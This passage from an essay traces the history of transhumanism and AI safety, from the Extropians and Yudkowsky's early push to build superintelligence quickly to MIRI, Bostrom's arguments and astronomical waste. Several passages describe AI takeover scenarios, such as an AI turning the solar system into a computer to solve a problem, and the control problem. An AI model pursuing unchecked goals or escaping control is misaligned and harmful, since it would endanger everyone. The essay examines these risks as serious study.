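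Bostrom and David Pearce, a British utilitarian, founded the World Transhumanist Association in early 1998 for transhumanists of every political view. They also wanted to make the subject academically respectable and rid it of the cultishness that some critics saw in earlier groups. The association published a declaration, a journal and a long FAQ, and held an annual conference called TransVision. Pearce himself wanted to abolish suffering in all animals, including humans, first with drugs and later perhaps with genetic engineering. After 2001 James Hughes, a sociologist, turned the association from a loose network into a registered non-profit with a constitution. It grew to about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries, and volunteers did all its work.

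The two groups differed mainly over how far transhumanism should depend on free markets. Bostrom wanted enhancement to be open to everyone, which is one reason to involve governments, while an Extropian would expect competition to work better. But the groups never separated completely. Max More contributed to the association's FAQ, and he later replaced his principle of "spontaneous order" with "open society", which still opposed authoritarian control but which people who weren't libertarians could accept.

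Both groups treated AI as one technology among several. Yudkowsky wanted an organisation that existed to build it.

### "As fast as possible"

On 18 November 1996 Yudkowsky announced two new web pages to the Extropians list in a message titled *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law* (1996). One page was a guide to increasing human intelligence with existing technology. The other offered an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

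Two weeks later, in *Re: Singularity-worship* (1996), Yudkowsky explained why he expected superintelligent beings to be ethical. People pursue most goals for the sake of other goals, as when someone crosses a room to get a tissue in order to stop an itch. Yudkowsky thought that such a chain ought to end in a goal that justifies itself, which he called the Meaning of Life. In his view, the goals that evolution gave us don't qualify, because they have no justification. A mind that questioned all its goals would look for the self-justifying one and, if it could override its built-in goals, would act on it. He therefore opposed giving machines anything like Asimov's laws of robotics, which might interfere with this process. He wrote that if our lives turned out to have no objective meaning, he did not, ethically speaking, care "if we get ground up for spare atoms".

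Yudkowsky later reconstructed a fuller version of the argument, which he dated to 1997, in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008). It uses expected utility, the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. If p is the probability that life has a meaning, the argument comes to this:

value of building a superintelligence − value of not building one = p × D + (1 − p) × 0

Yudkowsky concluded that building a superintelligence must be right. He reasoned that if life has no meaning, nothing is better or worse than anything else, so only the possibility that life has a meaning should affect the decision. People have argued about that meaning for thousands of years without settling it, so he thought they needed a superintelligence to find the answer.

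The second term drops out, but D need not be positive. If human lives matter and the superintelligence is indifferent to them, D is enormously negative. In 2008, Yudkowsky traced his error to thinking of "should" as a kind of force that would bind any mind that worked out what it should do, and to assuming that whatever could compel an arbitrary mind was what people mean by "right". He warned that he was reconstructing the argument from memory and couldn't bear to reread his old writing. But the message of December 1996 contains most of the same steps, so his reconstruction is probably fair.

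Yudkowsky also had a more practical reason to hurry. In *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), which he posted to the Extropians and two other lists on 1 January 2000, he called nanotechnology the technology most likely to wipe out the human race. He proposed building a "seed AI" before nanotechnology arrived. This program would start out less intelligent than a person and repeatedly redesign itself, much as Good had imagined. His target date was 2010, and preferably 2005. So he was already trying to prevent human extinction, by building an AI, before he saw AI as a possible cause of it.

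The plan called for open-source software, a new AI industry and a non-profit Singularity Institute, which he hoped would become "a popular cause among Silicon Valley millionaires". He expected opposition, and wanted his allies to fight any attempt to regulate AI, or to "evade those regulations if they are successful". He thought some laws might force the project to move to Australia or even China.

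In *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000), Eliezer Yudkowsky defined a singularitarian as someone who believes that creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and works to bring it about, whereas many transhumanists only expected it. A singularitarian also had to accept the same fate as everyone else, which excluded anyone who hoped to become the first uploaded mind and leave the rest of humanity behind. Yudkowsky wrote that several transhumanist philosophies were fundamentally selfish, which he attributed to an overreaction against communism.

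In February 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky started SL4, a mailing list for people who already took superintelligence seriously. The name stood for "Shock Level Four", the top level of his scale for ranking views of the future by how startling they were. On 27 July he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Georgia with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel. Atkins and Stoeckel, who later married, supplied the first funding.

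### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Around 2000, Yudkowsky began to study how to give an AI a morality, as insurance in case life turned out to be meaningless and the AI could not discover a morality for itself. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* (2008), he wrote that Friendly AI, his term for a self-improving AI that would remain benevolent, had been only "a contingency plan" at that stage. He still intended to start programming as soon as the institute had enough money.

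His writing at the time supports this. In April 2001 he revised *The Singularitarian Principles* to say that he had once been "sure that superintelligent meant super-ethical", and that Friendly AI had made things "a bit more complicated". The institute had by then dropped the idea of an open-source project in favour of a private team. In a note added to *The Plan to Singularity*, he attributed this change mainly to technical progress rather than safety, because he thought the progress would let a smaller group succeed.

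Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* came out in June 2001. Drexler endorsed it as chairman of the Foresight Institute, as did Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher at the company Webmind. Yudkowsky argued that an AI might quickly improve far beyond the human level, so a method of keeping it friendly must not depend on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs. He also argued that its designers should assume they could not restrain it by force. Vinge had said much the same about confinement. Yudkowsky wanted an AI that would keep doing the right thing even when its programmers had described the right thing badly.

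He considered a story in which someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and it turns the whole solar system into a computer to do so, killing everyone. He wrote that everyone who hears the story knows this is unfriendly. If an AI fully understood how people make such judgements, there might be no need to compromise. Understanding isn't enough by itself, because an AI could understand human judgements perfectly and still not act on them. Most of the document is about designing a goal system that would make an AI act on them.

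*Creating Friendly AI* is an early work of AI safety, but its aims are also transhumanist. In one short summary, Yudkowsky wrote that a Friendly AI should bring about, among other things, "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity". His politics had hardly changed, since he listed regulation and relinquishment (giving up a technology altogether) among the harmful policies and selective support for good projects as the helpful one.

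Eliezer Yudkowsky's larger change of view came in 2002. According to *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he had been comparing human intelligence with natural selection, which produces clever designs without foresight. He then invented a third thing for a science-fiction story, a physical effect that made a chosen outcome happen without any thinking. He decided that each of the three narrows the future to a small range of possibilities, and he called anything that does this an optimisation process.

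This gave Yudkowsky a new picture of an AI, in which one part predicts what each action would lead to and another part ranks the outcomes. An engineer could put in any ranking, and a sufficiently powerful system would steer the world towards whatever came top, without discovering along the way that it should pursue a different goal. Looking back, he concluded that his 1997 design would have wiped out humanity for nothing, filling the reachable universe with general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stores of energy with no use.

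One reader objected that plenty of minds, including the reader's own, don't work like this, and Yudkowsky agreed that humans don't. The objection is relevant to what most minds are like, but it doesn't justify the 1997 plan to build any superintelligence as fast as possible. That plan is safe only if every type of superintelligence people might build would be benevolent, so a single plausible exception is enough to reject it.

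According to *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Yudkowsky decided in late 2002 that he had to stop and say "I'm not ready". Until then, he had argued that if he slowed down to work on safety, less careful projects would win. He now thought that a project could be more careful than all its rivals and still kill everyone, because the difficulty of making AI safe doesn't depend on how well other projects are doing.

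His account of 2002 is harder to check than his account of the 1990s. He admitted he was unsure of the order of events, and a reader who remembered the period thought most of the change had happened about a year earlier. In 2003 the institute cancelled Flare, a programming language it had started developing for AI, which fits his account. But in April 2003 he wrote on SL4 that the institute needed bright programmers, so he still planned to build an AI, though no longer immediately.

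Yudkowsky still supported human enhancement. In a message of 9 December 2002, which a reader later quoted in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he wrote that he would like to see organisations working on human intelligence. He offered them his ideas if someone would provide at least $100 million a year and resolve the legal problems with the US Food and Drug Administration. Nobody was funding that work, and computers kept getting faster, so he continued working on AI.

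### What the institute said it was for

The Singularity Institute's tax filings suggest that it shifted from speeding up AI to working on safety more gradually than many accounts suggest. Issa Rice's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* collects the purposes it declared in those filings.

| Year | Declared purpose |
|---|---|
| 2000–2006 | "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" |
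| 2007 | "developing safe, stable, and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence" |
| 2010–2012 | To develop "the theory and particulars" of safe self-improving AI, foster a community of researchers, and improve humanity's chances of surviving new technology |
| 2013 | To "ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact", by research, publicity and advice, and "as necessary" by building one |

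The word "Friendly" appears from the start, but the filing for 2000 was probably not due until 2001, when Yudkowsky was already drafting *Creating Friendly AI*, so its use there doesn't prove that safety was part of the purpose in July 2000. The word also meant less to him then than it did after 2002.

The bigger change was in the institute's plans. Until 2007 it planned to build an AI. From 2010 it planned to produce theory and build a community, and by 2013 it allowed that somebody else might build the AI, though it kept the option of building one itself. Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) records Yudkowsky saying at a meeting in October 2013 that civilisation was not handling the problem on its own, "so our mission: just go do it".

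### Money, summits and blogs

The institute kept close ties to organised transhumanism for years after Yudkowsky changed his mind. It sponsored the TransVision conference in 2004 and 2005, and gave a talk at a life-extension conference. In 2004 it put Michael Anissimov, a well-known transhumanist volunteer, in charge of advocacy. In February 2005 it moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area, where many millionaires lived.

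Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, led a fundraising drive for the Singularity Institute in the winter of 2005–06 that matched donations up to $100,000, and he joined its board of advisers in February 2006. He also helped to pay for the first Singularity Summit, a one-day meeting at Stanford University in May 2006, which the *San Francisco Chronicle* described as a coming-out party for transhumanism. The summit was then held every year until 2012.

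The institute launched the summits with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose best-selling books had made the word "singularity" famous. Kurzweil used the word for the point at which steadily accelerating technology would transform human life, which he expected in the 2040s, while Yudkowsky used it for Good's intelligence explosion. Joshua Fox, a supporter of the institute, wrote in *The Singularity Wars* (2013) that the summits were "always off-topic" for the institute, because speakers talked about any advanced technology that interested them. The summits' value to the institute was publicity. Kurzweil was on its board for several years, but someone who had read the minutes told Fox that, because of a misunderstanding, Kurzweil hadn't known he was a member for most of that time.

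In 2005 Bostrom became director of the new Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, part of a school endowed by the computing author James Martin. The institute studied both the hopes and the dangers in the forecast that the two movements shared. Sandberg, who came from the transhumanist mailing lists, worked with Bostrom on how a brain might be copied into software, while others studied the risk of human extinction. Bostrom and the physicist Milan Ćirković also edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), for which Yudkowsky wrote two chapters, one of them on AI. Oxford University Press published the book, which gave his arguments an academic standing that the Singularity Institute could not have given them.

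Hanson's career shows how closely these groups overlapped. He had been a regular on the Extropians list, and in November 2006 he started the blog *Overcoming Bias*, where Yudkowsky became the other main writer. The Oxford institute sponsored the blog, according to the encyclopedia entry *Eliezer Yudkowsky*. By 2013, when the Singularity Institute published *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* under its new name, Hanson was also a research associate at Oxford. Despite these ties, he disagreed with Yudkowsky in the book and did not believe that one AI would suddenly leave the rest of the world behind.

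In February 2009 Yudkowsky founded *LessWrong*, a community blog about clear thinking, partly to recruit people. His writing about AI had not brought in enough people who could reason sensibly about the future, so he taught the reasoning first. This seems to have worked, since many of the institute's visiting fellows had discovered it through the site. He also wrote a long piece of Harry Potter fan fiction for the same purpose, and at least four of the institute's major donors in 2013 had first encountered the institute's work through that story.

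The institute was still small and not very well run. In 2009 it discovered that a former contractor had stolen $118,803. Its next big appeal ran from December 2010 to January 2011. Edwin Evans and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped to create Skype, provided the money to match donations up to a total of $125,000.

Tallinn gave because he accepted the argument about risk, and he defended it in a 2011 debate with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky asked why engineers could not build a computer that only predicted the results of people's possible actions and took no action itself. Tallinn answered that working out the prediction could itself be dangerous, because the machine might turn the planet into computer hardware to get the answer or check it (GiveWell, 2011).

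Karnofsky had already written, in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), that the risks and benefits of AI were enormous and that it was a shame so many people laughed at them. He did not recommend donating to the Singularity Institute. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), he thought the case for giving it some funding was stronger than the case for giving it as much as it already had. Luke Muehlhauser, who became its director in 2011, admitted that as a new intern he had felt uncomfortable asking people to donate, because he could see the institute from the inside "and it wasn't pretty".

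Under Muehlhauser the institute gave up most of what it shared with the wider transhumanist movement. In 2012 it turned its rationality training into a separate organisation. That December it announced the sale of the summit to Singularity University, which Kurzweil had co-founded to teach people about new technology. The institute also gave up the word "singularity" to the buyer. On 30 January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, and concentrated on mathematical research into how an AI could reason reliably about itself. Fox thought the new name also helped by avoiding "artificial intelligence", a term that had put off software companies since the field's failures around 1990. Anissimov left the institute in January 2013 as well.

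### From the mailing lists to the AI companies

Shane Legg, a researcher from New Zealand, is the clearest link between these circles and the companies that went on to build advanced AI. In 2008 he argued with Yudkowsky in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. Legg understood Yudkowsky's plan as solving Friendly AI first and then building a powerful AI, which he thought was risky. He thought a researcher without a definite design would probably miss something important about safety. He also thought solving Friendliness would probably take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a group that started with Friendliness was unlikely to be the first to build one.

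Yudkowsky replied that Friendliness was not a part one could add later, because "Do the right thing" described the whole AI. Legg answered that this did not change his point, which was that Yudkowsky's small group was attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods, so its work was unlikely to affect the future of humanity. Another reader replied that, in that case, "we're all doomed".

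In 2010 Legg founded DeepMind, a company that aimed to build superintelligence, in London with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Legg and Hassabis both spoke at that year's Singularity Summit in San Francisco, which the institute ran partly to warn people about superintelligence. Hassabis has told interviewers that he used the occasion to meet Thiel, one of the institute's donors. The summit thus helped DeepMind find one of its first investors. Google bought the company in January 2014.

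These contacts are all on record, but their influence on what DeepMind did is much less certain. Legg believed before the company existed that safety work should go together with building, and his later actions are consistent with that view, but he may have reached it without Yudkowsky. The press reported that DeepMind's founders had asked Google for an ethics board as a condition of the sale. They could have got that idea from the summits, Legg's own research or ordinary caution. The company's technical methods, which were neural networks and learning by trial and error, came from university laboratories and not from the Extropians. Without Thiel, Hassabis might have found another investor.

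Dario Amodei, who later became chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, joined the first telephone call between Karnofsky and Tallinn in 2011, according to Rice's timeline. He and the researcher Jacob Steinhardt also attended the October 2013 meeting with Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser. Karnofsky opened that meeting by saying that he, Amodei and Steinhardt often told one another that they couldn't believe what MIRI was doing, and that it was "a bad strategy". Amodei clearly knew MIRI's arguments years before he ran an AI company, but the same record shows that he doubted its judgement about what to do.

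Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to people who had not followed the mailing lists. He considered several routes to superintelligence, including AI, brain emulation, genetic selection and links between brains and computers, a list close to Vinge's of 1993. But most of the book is about how people could control a machine more intelligent than themselves. Enhancement, which had been the Extropians' goal, appears mainly as another route to superintelligence and as something that might make the control problem easier or harder.

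In August 2014 Elon Musk recommended Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In December 2015 he and others founded OpenAI, and Peter Thiel was among those who promised it money. Bostrom's book did not necessarily lead to the company, because Musk had already invested in DeepMind before the book came out, partly, he said, to keep an eye on what DeepMind was doing.

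## The premises both movements accept

The people who moved between the mailing lists, the institutes and the AI companies disagreed about how fast to build AI and whether anyone could control it, but many of them shared the five premises below. Neither movement's central position depends on all five.

| Premise | Do transhumanists need it? | Do AI safety researchers need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Minds can run on material other than brains | Only for mind uploading and similar plans | In part: machines must be able to do what minds do, but need not be conscious |
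| Human intelligence is far from the highest possible | Only to raise intelligence far above its present range | Yes, to fear superintelligence |
| Technology could pass the human level soon enough to matter now | No | In part: a fair chance is enough |
| Present human nature has no special claim to be final | Yes | No |
| The long future is so valuable that affecting it slightly outweighs most other things | No | No |

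### Minds on other material

Substrate independence is the view that having a mind depends on a system's organisation and not on its material. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, took this view "as a given", though he needed only a modest version of it. He assumed that a computer would have experiences if it copied the brain's computational processes in fine enough detail, perhaps down to individual synapses (the junctions between nerve cells). He accepted that brain chemicals matter, but only through their effect on those processes. He did not assume that behaving like a person is enough to make a program conscious.

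The premise combines two claims, that a machine could do whatever a mind does and that such a machine would be conscious. Anyone who hopes to survive as an upload has to accept both, because a copy that talked like them but felt nothing would not be survival. Someone who wants a drug to improve their memory doesn't have to accept either claim, and AI safety researchers have to accept only the first.

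The best-known objection is about experience and understanding. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a set of rules in English for responding to Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols, based only on their shapes. He doesn't know that the symbols he receives are a story and some questions about it, or that the symbols he hands back are the answers. He becomes so good at this that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

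Some AI researchers replied that the whole system, including the rules and the scratch paper, understands Chinese even if the man does not. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. But this assumes that any understanding in the process would have to be his. Penrose (1990), an Oxford mathematical physicist, also rejects the idea that running a program is enough for consciousness. But he pointed out that if following a program did produce awareness, the person following it would not necessarily share it.

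Searle accepted that things other than brains might have minds. He called it "an empirical question" whether Martians could think with different chemistry. But he denied that a program is what makes something a mind, which counts against the hope that people could become software. Searle compared a simulated mind to a simulated rainstorm, which doesn't make anything wet. The comparison isn't decisive, because a simulated pocket calculator does add. The dispute is over whether understanding is more like rain or more like addition, and the Chinese room argument mostly relies on the intuition that it is like rain.

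In his 2014 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Searle used the same reasoning to dismiss the danger from AI. He argued that a machine without consciousness has no real motives, so it could not set out to destroy us. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) points out that Bostrom had called his definition of superintelligence "noncommittal regarding qualia", or conscious experience. It also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who was worried about "simply the ability to make high-quality decisions" in pursuit of the wrong goal. Deep Blue's victory over the chess champion Garry Kasparov did not depend on whether it knew it was playing chess. Software can also do harm without malice, as in 2012, when faulty trading software cost Knight Capital $440 million in forty-five minutes.

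Searle's Chinese room supports this reply. Searle stipulates that his answers are as good as a native speaker's, so he grants that a program could match a person's performance without understanding anything. If the people outside the room asked how to break into a bank's computers, they could use his answers as well as they could use a native speaker's.

Penrose's own objection would matter far more to AI safety, because he denies the claim about ability too. He thinks that conscious thought depends on physical processes that no computer can simulate, probably at a scale between the quantum and the everyday, so an ordinary computer could never properly reproduce even the outward signs of consciousness. If he is right, people have little to fear from superintelligent software, though he left open whether a different kind of device might use the same physics as the brain.

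His main evidence comes from mathematics. Kurt Gödel had proved that any consistent formal system (a set of axioms and rules) that includes basic arithmetic leaves some true sentence unproved. A mathematician can apparently see that this sentence is true, and so can do something that the system can't. The same goes for every such system, so no computer program could capture everything that mathematicians do. The philosopher J. R. Lucas had published an argument of this kind in 1961, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*.

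In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, Chalmers (1995) replies that people can see that the sentence is true only if they know that the system is consistent. If the system that captures our reasoning is as complicated as a brain, we have no reason to think we could know this. Penrose's further argument assumes that we know our own reasoning is sound. Chalmers answers that this assumption alone leads to a contradiction, even for a reasoner that is not a computer. For example, a reasoner who was certain of being consistent would see that believing the sentence "I do not believe this sentence" would make them inconsistent, and conclude that they did not believe it. They would then notice that this makes the sentence true, and so believe it after all. Penrose therefore can't attribute the contradiction to the assumption that our minds are computers.

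Recent events also count against Penrose. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's AI model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. Independent mathematicians ran several proof-checking programs on the proof's 17 million lines of code and confirmed that every step was valid (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The result leaves little reason to expect that mathematical insight will stay beyond computers in practice, though it doesn't refute the argument from Gödel, which concerns what computers could never do even in principle.

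De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a real proof must give people insight, and that the AI proofs have not done so. Like the Chinese room argument, their objection is about understanding and gives no reason to think the machines are less capable.

### Intelligence above the human level

Good and Vinge both assumed that minds could be far more intelligent than ours. One reason to agree is that computers could have far more computing power than the brain. Bostrom cites estimates that the brain performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations a second, and a design by Drexler for a computer the size of a sugar cube, not counting its cooling and power supply, that would perform 10²¹. On these figures, the computer would do as much computing as ten thousand to ten million brains. Computing power isn't the same as intelligence, but the brain is unlikely to be the best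 possible design, because evolution had to fit it through the birth canal and run it on about as much power as a dim light bulb.

The physicist David Deutsch, probably the best-known dissenter, argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people can in principle understand anything that any mind can understand. On this view, a machine could surpass us only in speed and memory, and we could add to our own. Even if Deutsch is right, a large advantage in speed might be enough to make a machine dangerous. The prisoner in Vinge's thought experiment has the same kind of mind as the jailers but thinks a million times faster.

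Mathematics also provides direct evidence. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to remember the proof as the point when machines surpassed them in what may be the hardest kind of thinking people do. Mathematics may be a special case, because computers can check proofs automatically and few other kinds of work are so easy to assess. Still, the best human mathematicians were evidently not close to the upper limit of mathematical ability.

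Fear of superintelligence depends on this premise, but the transhumanist goal of staying healthy for three hundred years does not. Without the premise, there would still be a lesser worry that people might struggle to control millions of copies of an AI no smarter than a good engineer.

### How soon it might happen

Moravec and Vinge expected machines to match or surpass people within a few decades. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whom MIRI quotes at length, told everyone to relax. He pointed out that aircraft had been flying for more than a century before engineers could get one to land on a branch like a bird, which took new mathematics as well as faster computers. He also cited a study of 95 forecasts of human-level AI, which found no difference between experts and non-experts and a strong tendency to predict its arrival in 15 to 25 years. Brooks concluded that nobody knew when it would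 arrive, but said that if we were "spectacularly lucky", we would have AI with the intentionality of a lizard within thirty years.

Kaj Sotala, one of that study's researchers, replied that if nobody knows when human-level AI will arrive, nobody should be confident that it is far away. This seems right. Brooks's lizard comparison has also proved a poor guide to what AI would be able to do. The doubters have since changed their argument. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a "replacement doctrine", whose supporters expect AI to take over much of people's work without ending civilisation or fundamentally changing it.

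The case for starting AI safety research early requires only a fair chance that superintelligence will arrive before people know how to make it safe, not confidence in an early date. In a 2013 survey, the median response from the most cited authors in AI was a 90 per cent chance that machines would be able to do most human jobs by 2070. Bostrom thought they were overconfident and should have given later dates more probability. He still wanted people to start work on safety, because safe AI may take longer to develop than AI. As MIRI puts it, learning that AI was 200 years away would be little consolation if safe AI were 250 years away.

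Transhumanists don't need a forecast about machines. Haldane and Huxley hoped to improve people without one. A doctor could defend a treatment that slows ageing by its benefit to the patient, and a parent could defend a genetic change by its benefit to the child. Bostrom notes that his simulation argument works equally well if people take hundreds of thousands of years to reach a posthuman stage. The case for enhancement might even be stronger if superintelligence arrives late. If no machine is going to cure ageing in the next century, people will have to do the research themselves, and better memories and longer careers would help.

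### Whether human nature should stay as it is

A transhumanist has to believe that human nature need not stay as it is. This idea is much older than the technology. In the *Oration on the Dignity of Man* (1486), the Italian philosopher Giovanni Pico della Mirandola imagined God telling Adam that he had no fixed form and could shape himself as he chose. Darwin later supplied a different reason to believe it. If humans evolved, the present species is one stage in a long process, and natural selection favoured traits that led to more descendants, whether or not they made anyone happy or wise. Huxley's 1957 essay on transhumanism also starts from evolution.

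The political theorist Francis Fukuyama made the best-known objection in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002). He argued that equal rights rest on a nature that all people share, so changing that nature could undermine the reason for treating everyone as equals. A transhumanist can answer that rights depend on something narrower, such as the ability to suffer or to make choices, which enhanced people would still have. It is harder to say whether enhanced people would still respect everyone else, and Bernal had already doubted it in 1929.

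An AI safety researcher could agree completely with Fukuyama. People who want humans to stay exactly as they are have an additional reason to fear superintelligence, because they would regard a machine that rewrote human biology as a disaster even if it killed nobody. Amadori and colleagues set out the main argument for expecting extinction, which is that people are on course to build superintelligence before they know how to control it, and could not regain control once its goals conflicted with theirs. A person can accept every step of this argument without having any view about posthumans or the distant future.

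Pueyo (2018) is an ecologist who supports degrowth, a movement that wants smaller economies and a fairer distribution of what they produce. In *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, he regards a world ruled by friendly superintelligence as a techno-utopia, but he still fears superintelligence. In his thought experiment, engineers have solved the technical side of alignment, and firms run by superintelligent machines compete under very few legal limits. Firms that keep more of their earnings grow faster and displace the others, so every firm is under pressure to pay out less. Wages fall to subsistence, or to nothing if machines are cheaper. Payments to investors also disappear, because a firm with no owners to pay would outgrow one that had them, so the rich would be no safer than anyone else.

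Governments might well step in before things got that far, and Pueyo's scenario assumes that they don't. But he reaches it without wanting to transform human beings or giving any weight to future generations.

### Astronomical waste

The premise about the long future affects how people rank extending life and preventing an AI catastrophe against everything else they could do. Neither movement needs the premise, since a longer life is good for the person who lives it and a machine that killed everyone would be terrible for its victims. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) is the most influential statement of the premise. It begins with the energy that stars radiate into empty space, and estimates how many people that energy could support in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own.

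1. The supercluster contains about 10¹³ stars.
2. With advanced technology, the resources of each star could support about 10⁴² computer operations a second.
3. Simulating one human mind takes about 10¹⁷ operations a second, and simulating its surroundings adds little.
4. So the supercluster could support 10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷, or 10³⁸, human minds at a time.
5. If each mind lives for about a century, a century's delay in settling the supercluster costs 10³⁸ lives. A century has about three billion seconds, so the loss is roughly 10²⁹ lives per second.

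Readers who side with Searle may not count simulated minds as people, so Bostrom also gave a figure for biological humans. If each star could support ten billion of them, the supercluster would hold 10²³, and each second of delay would mean the loss of more than ten trillion lives.

So far this argument favors speed. If one second less of delay is worth ten trillion lives, hardly any charity could do as much good as slightly accelerating technology. Yudkowsky had wanted to reach the singularity as fast as possible for other reasons, and these numbers seem to support that goal.

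Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion, because people could also lose all of those lives by never settling space at all. He did not write out the comparison as a formula, but a simple version is

expected value = p × v × (T − d)

Here p is the probability that humanity survives to settle the supercluster, v is the value of each year afterwards, T is the number of years for which its resources would last, and d is the delay in years. Raising p by one percentage point is worth any delay shorter than

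d = 0.01 × T ÷ (p + 0.01)

Galaxies last for billions of years. If a civilization could use them for one billion years and has a 99% chance of surviving to do so, raising that chance by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years. If the chance is only 50%, the extra point is worth a delay of nearly 20 million years. Bostrom gives the figure as "over 10 million years".

Because v drops out of the second formula, the comparison depends on T being enormous compared with any delay people could realistically cause, not on whether the supercluster would hold 10³⁸ simulated minds or 10²³ biological people. A ten-year delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by as little as one in a hundred million. Bostrom therefore told utilitarians to "Minimize existential risk!" and to make this their first four priorities.

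Bostrom coined the phrase "astronomical waste" for the loss from expanding into space late. According to the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, writers who discuss extinction in these terms now typically mean the loss from failing to expand at all.

Under this argument, delay is valuable only if it makes people safer, and someone who could speed up a protective technology should do so. The argument applies to asteroids and engineered diseases as much as to AI. It supports work on AI safety only if AI is a substantial part of the risk and people can reduce that risk.

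The formula assumes that if humanity survives the present danger, it will be safe for as long as the stars last. If humanity instead faced a 1 per cent risk of extinction every century, it could expect to last about 10,000 years. Removing one percentage point of today's risk would then be worth about a century of delay instead of ten million years.

Bostrom was writing mainly for total utilitarians, who judge an outcome by the sum of everyone's well-being, including that of people who could exist as well as those who do. He noted that others could reach the same conclusion if a large part of what they value adds up across people and does not lose much value with time. If future lives were discounted by even 1 per cent a year, a one-percentage-point gain in safety would justify only a year or two of delay.

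A more basic objection is that people who never exist lose nothing. The philosopher Jan Narveson argued in the 1970s that morality gives us reason to make people happy, but none to create happy people. On this view, which philosophers call person-affecting, the 10²⁹ lives a second are not a loss to anyone. Even on this view, Bostrom estimated, sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then alive, so cutting the risk by one percentage point would do as much good as saving 60 million of them.

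People who care only about those now alive therefore have ample reason to fear superintelligence, if they think it at all likely to kill everyone. But they can no longer claim that reducing this risk outweighs nearly everything else. Bostrom thought it would then be one cause among others, such as poverty, hunger and disease, and that the best cause for each person would depend on where they could help most. Safety would also no longer always come before speed, because some people now alive might die of old age while waiting for a technology that could have saved them.

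## The case for enhancing people, and whether it can keep pace with AI

Transhumanists defend enhancement mainly as a benefit to the person who chooses it. The idea that enhanced people might also protect humanity from AI came later. Protecting humanity would require much more of the technology, which would have to arrive in time and make people much more capable.

### What transhumanists hope to gain

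Max More wrote for people who wanted to change themselves. In the 1992 version of the Extropian principles, republished by the Lifeboat Foundation, "boundless expansion" means seeking more intelligence, wisdom and personal power, an unlimited lifespan and "infinite existence". In *Extropian Principles 3.0*, More (1998) increased the number of principles from five to seven and asked readers for criticism. In *Principles of Extropy*, More (2003) used a milder tone, writing of "effectiveness" instead of personal power and an "open-ended" lifespan instead of an unlimited one.

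His argument stayed much the same. Evolution left people with short lives, limited minds and hostile impulses, and he thought it absurd to accept these limits just because they are natural. He saw present humans as a stage between their animal ancestors and a posthuman future. People should work on themselves first, he thought, and influence others by example. He expected intelligent technology to end up inside people, in what he called a "posthuman synthesis", so he had little reason to imagine a race between people and machines. Humanity+'s *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* calls his principles the first comprehensive and explicit statement of transhumanism. (Humanity+ is the current name of the World Transhumanist Association.)

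More, Bostrom and Pearce were also among the 22 people who drafted *The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998), a shorter statement for the whole movement. It favoured giving people wide choice in using techniques for improving memory and concentration, extending life and having children. The version that Humanity+ adopted in 2009 also calls for heavy funding to reduce existential risks, and extends moral concern to animals and any future artificial intellects. The drafters evidently saw safety as part of their subject, but they did not explain what should happen if one person's chosen enhancement endangered everyone else.

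Bostrom gave a more philosophical argument in *Transhumanist Values* (2005). Our brains, senses and lifespans let us experience only a small part of the possible ways to live, think and feel. A chimpanzee can't appreciate what people get from philosophy or a symphony, and we may be just as unable to appreciate what a posthuman could enjoy. Some of those experiences might be extremely valuable even by our current values, because we might want them if we knew what they were like. Bostrom concluded that people should have the chance to explore them, provided the world is secure, technology keeps advancing and everyone has access.

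If we can't imagine these experiences, we can't know that they are good, and some may be dreadful. The argument for enhancement therefore supports gradual, reversible changes much better than it supports a single leap.

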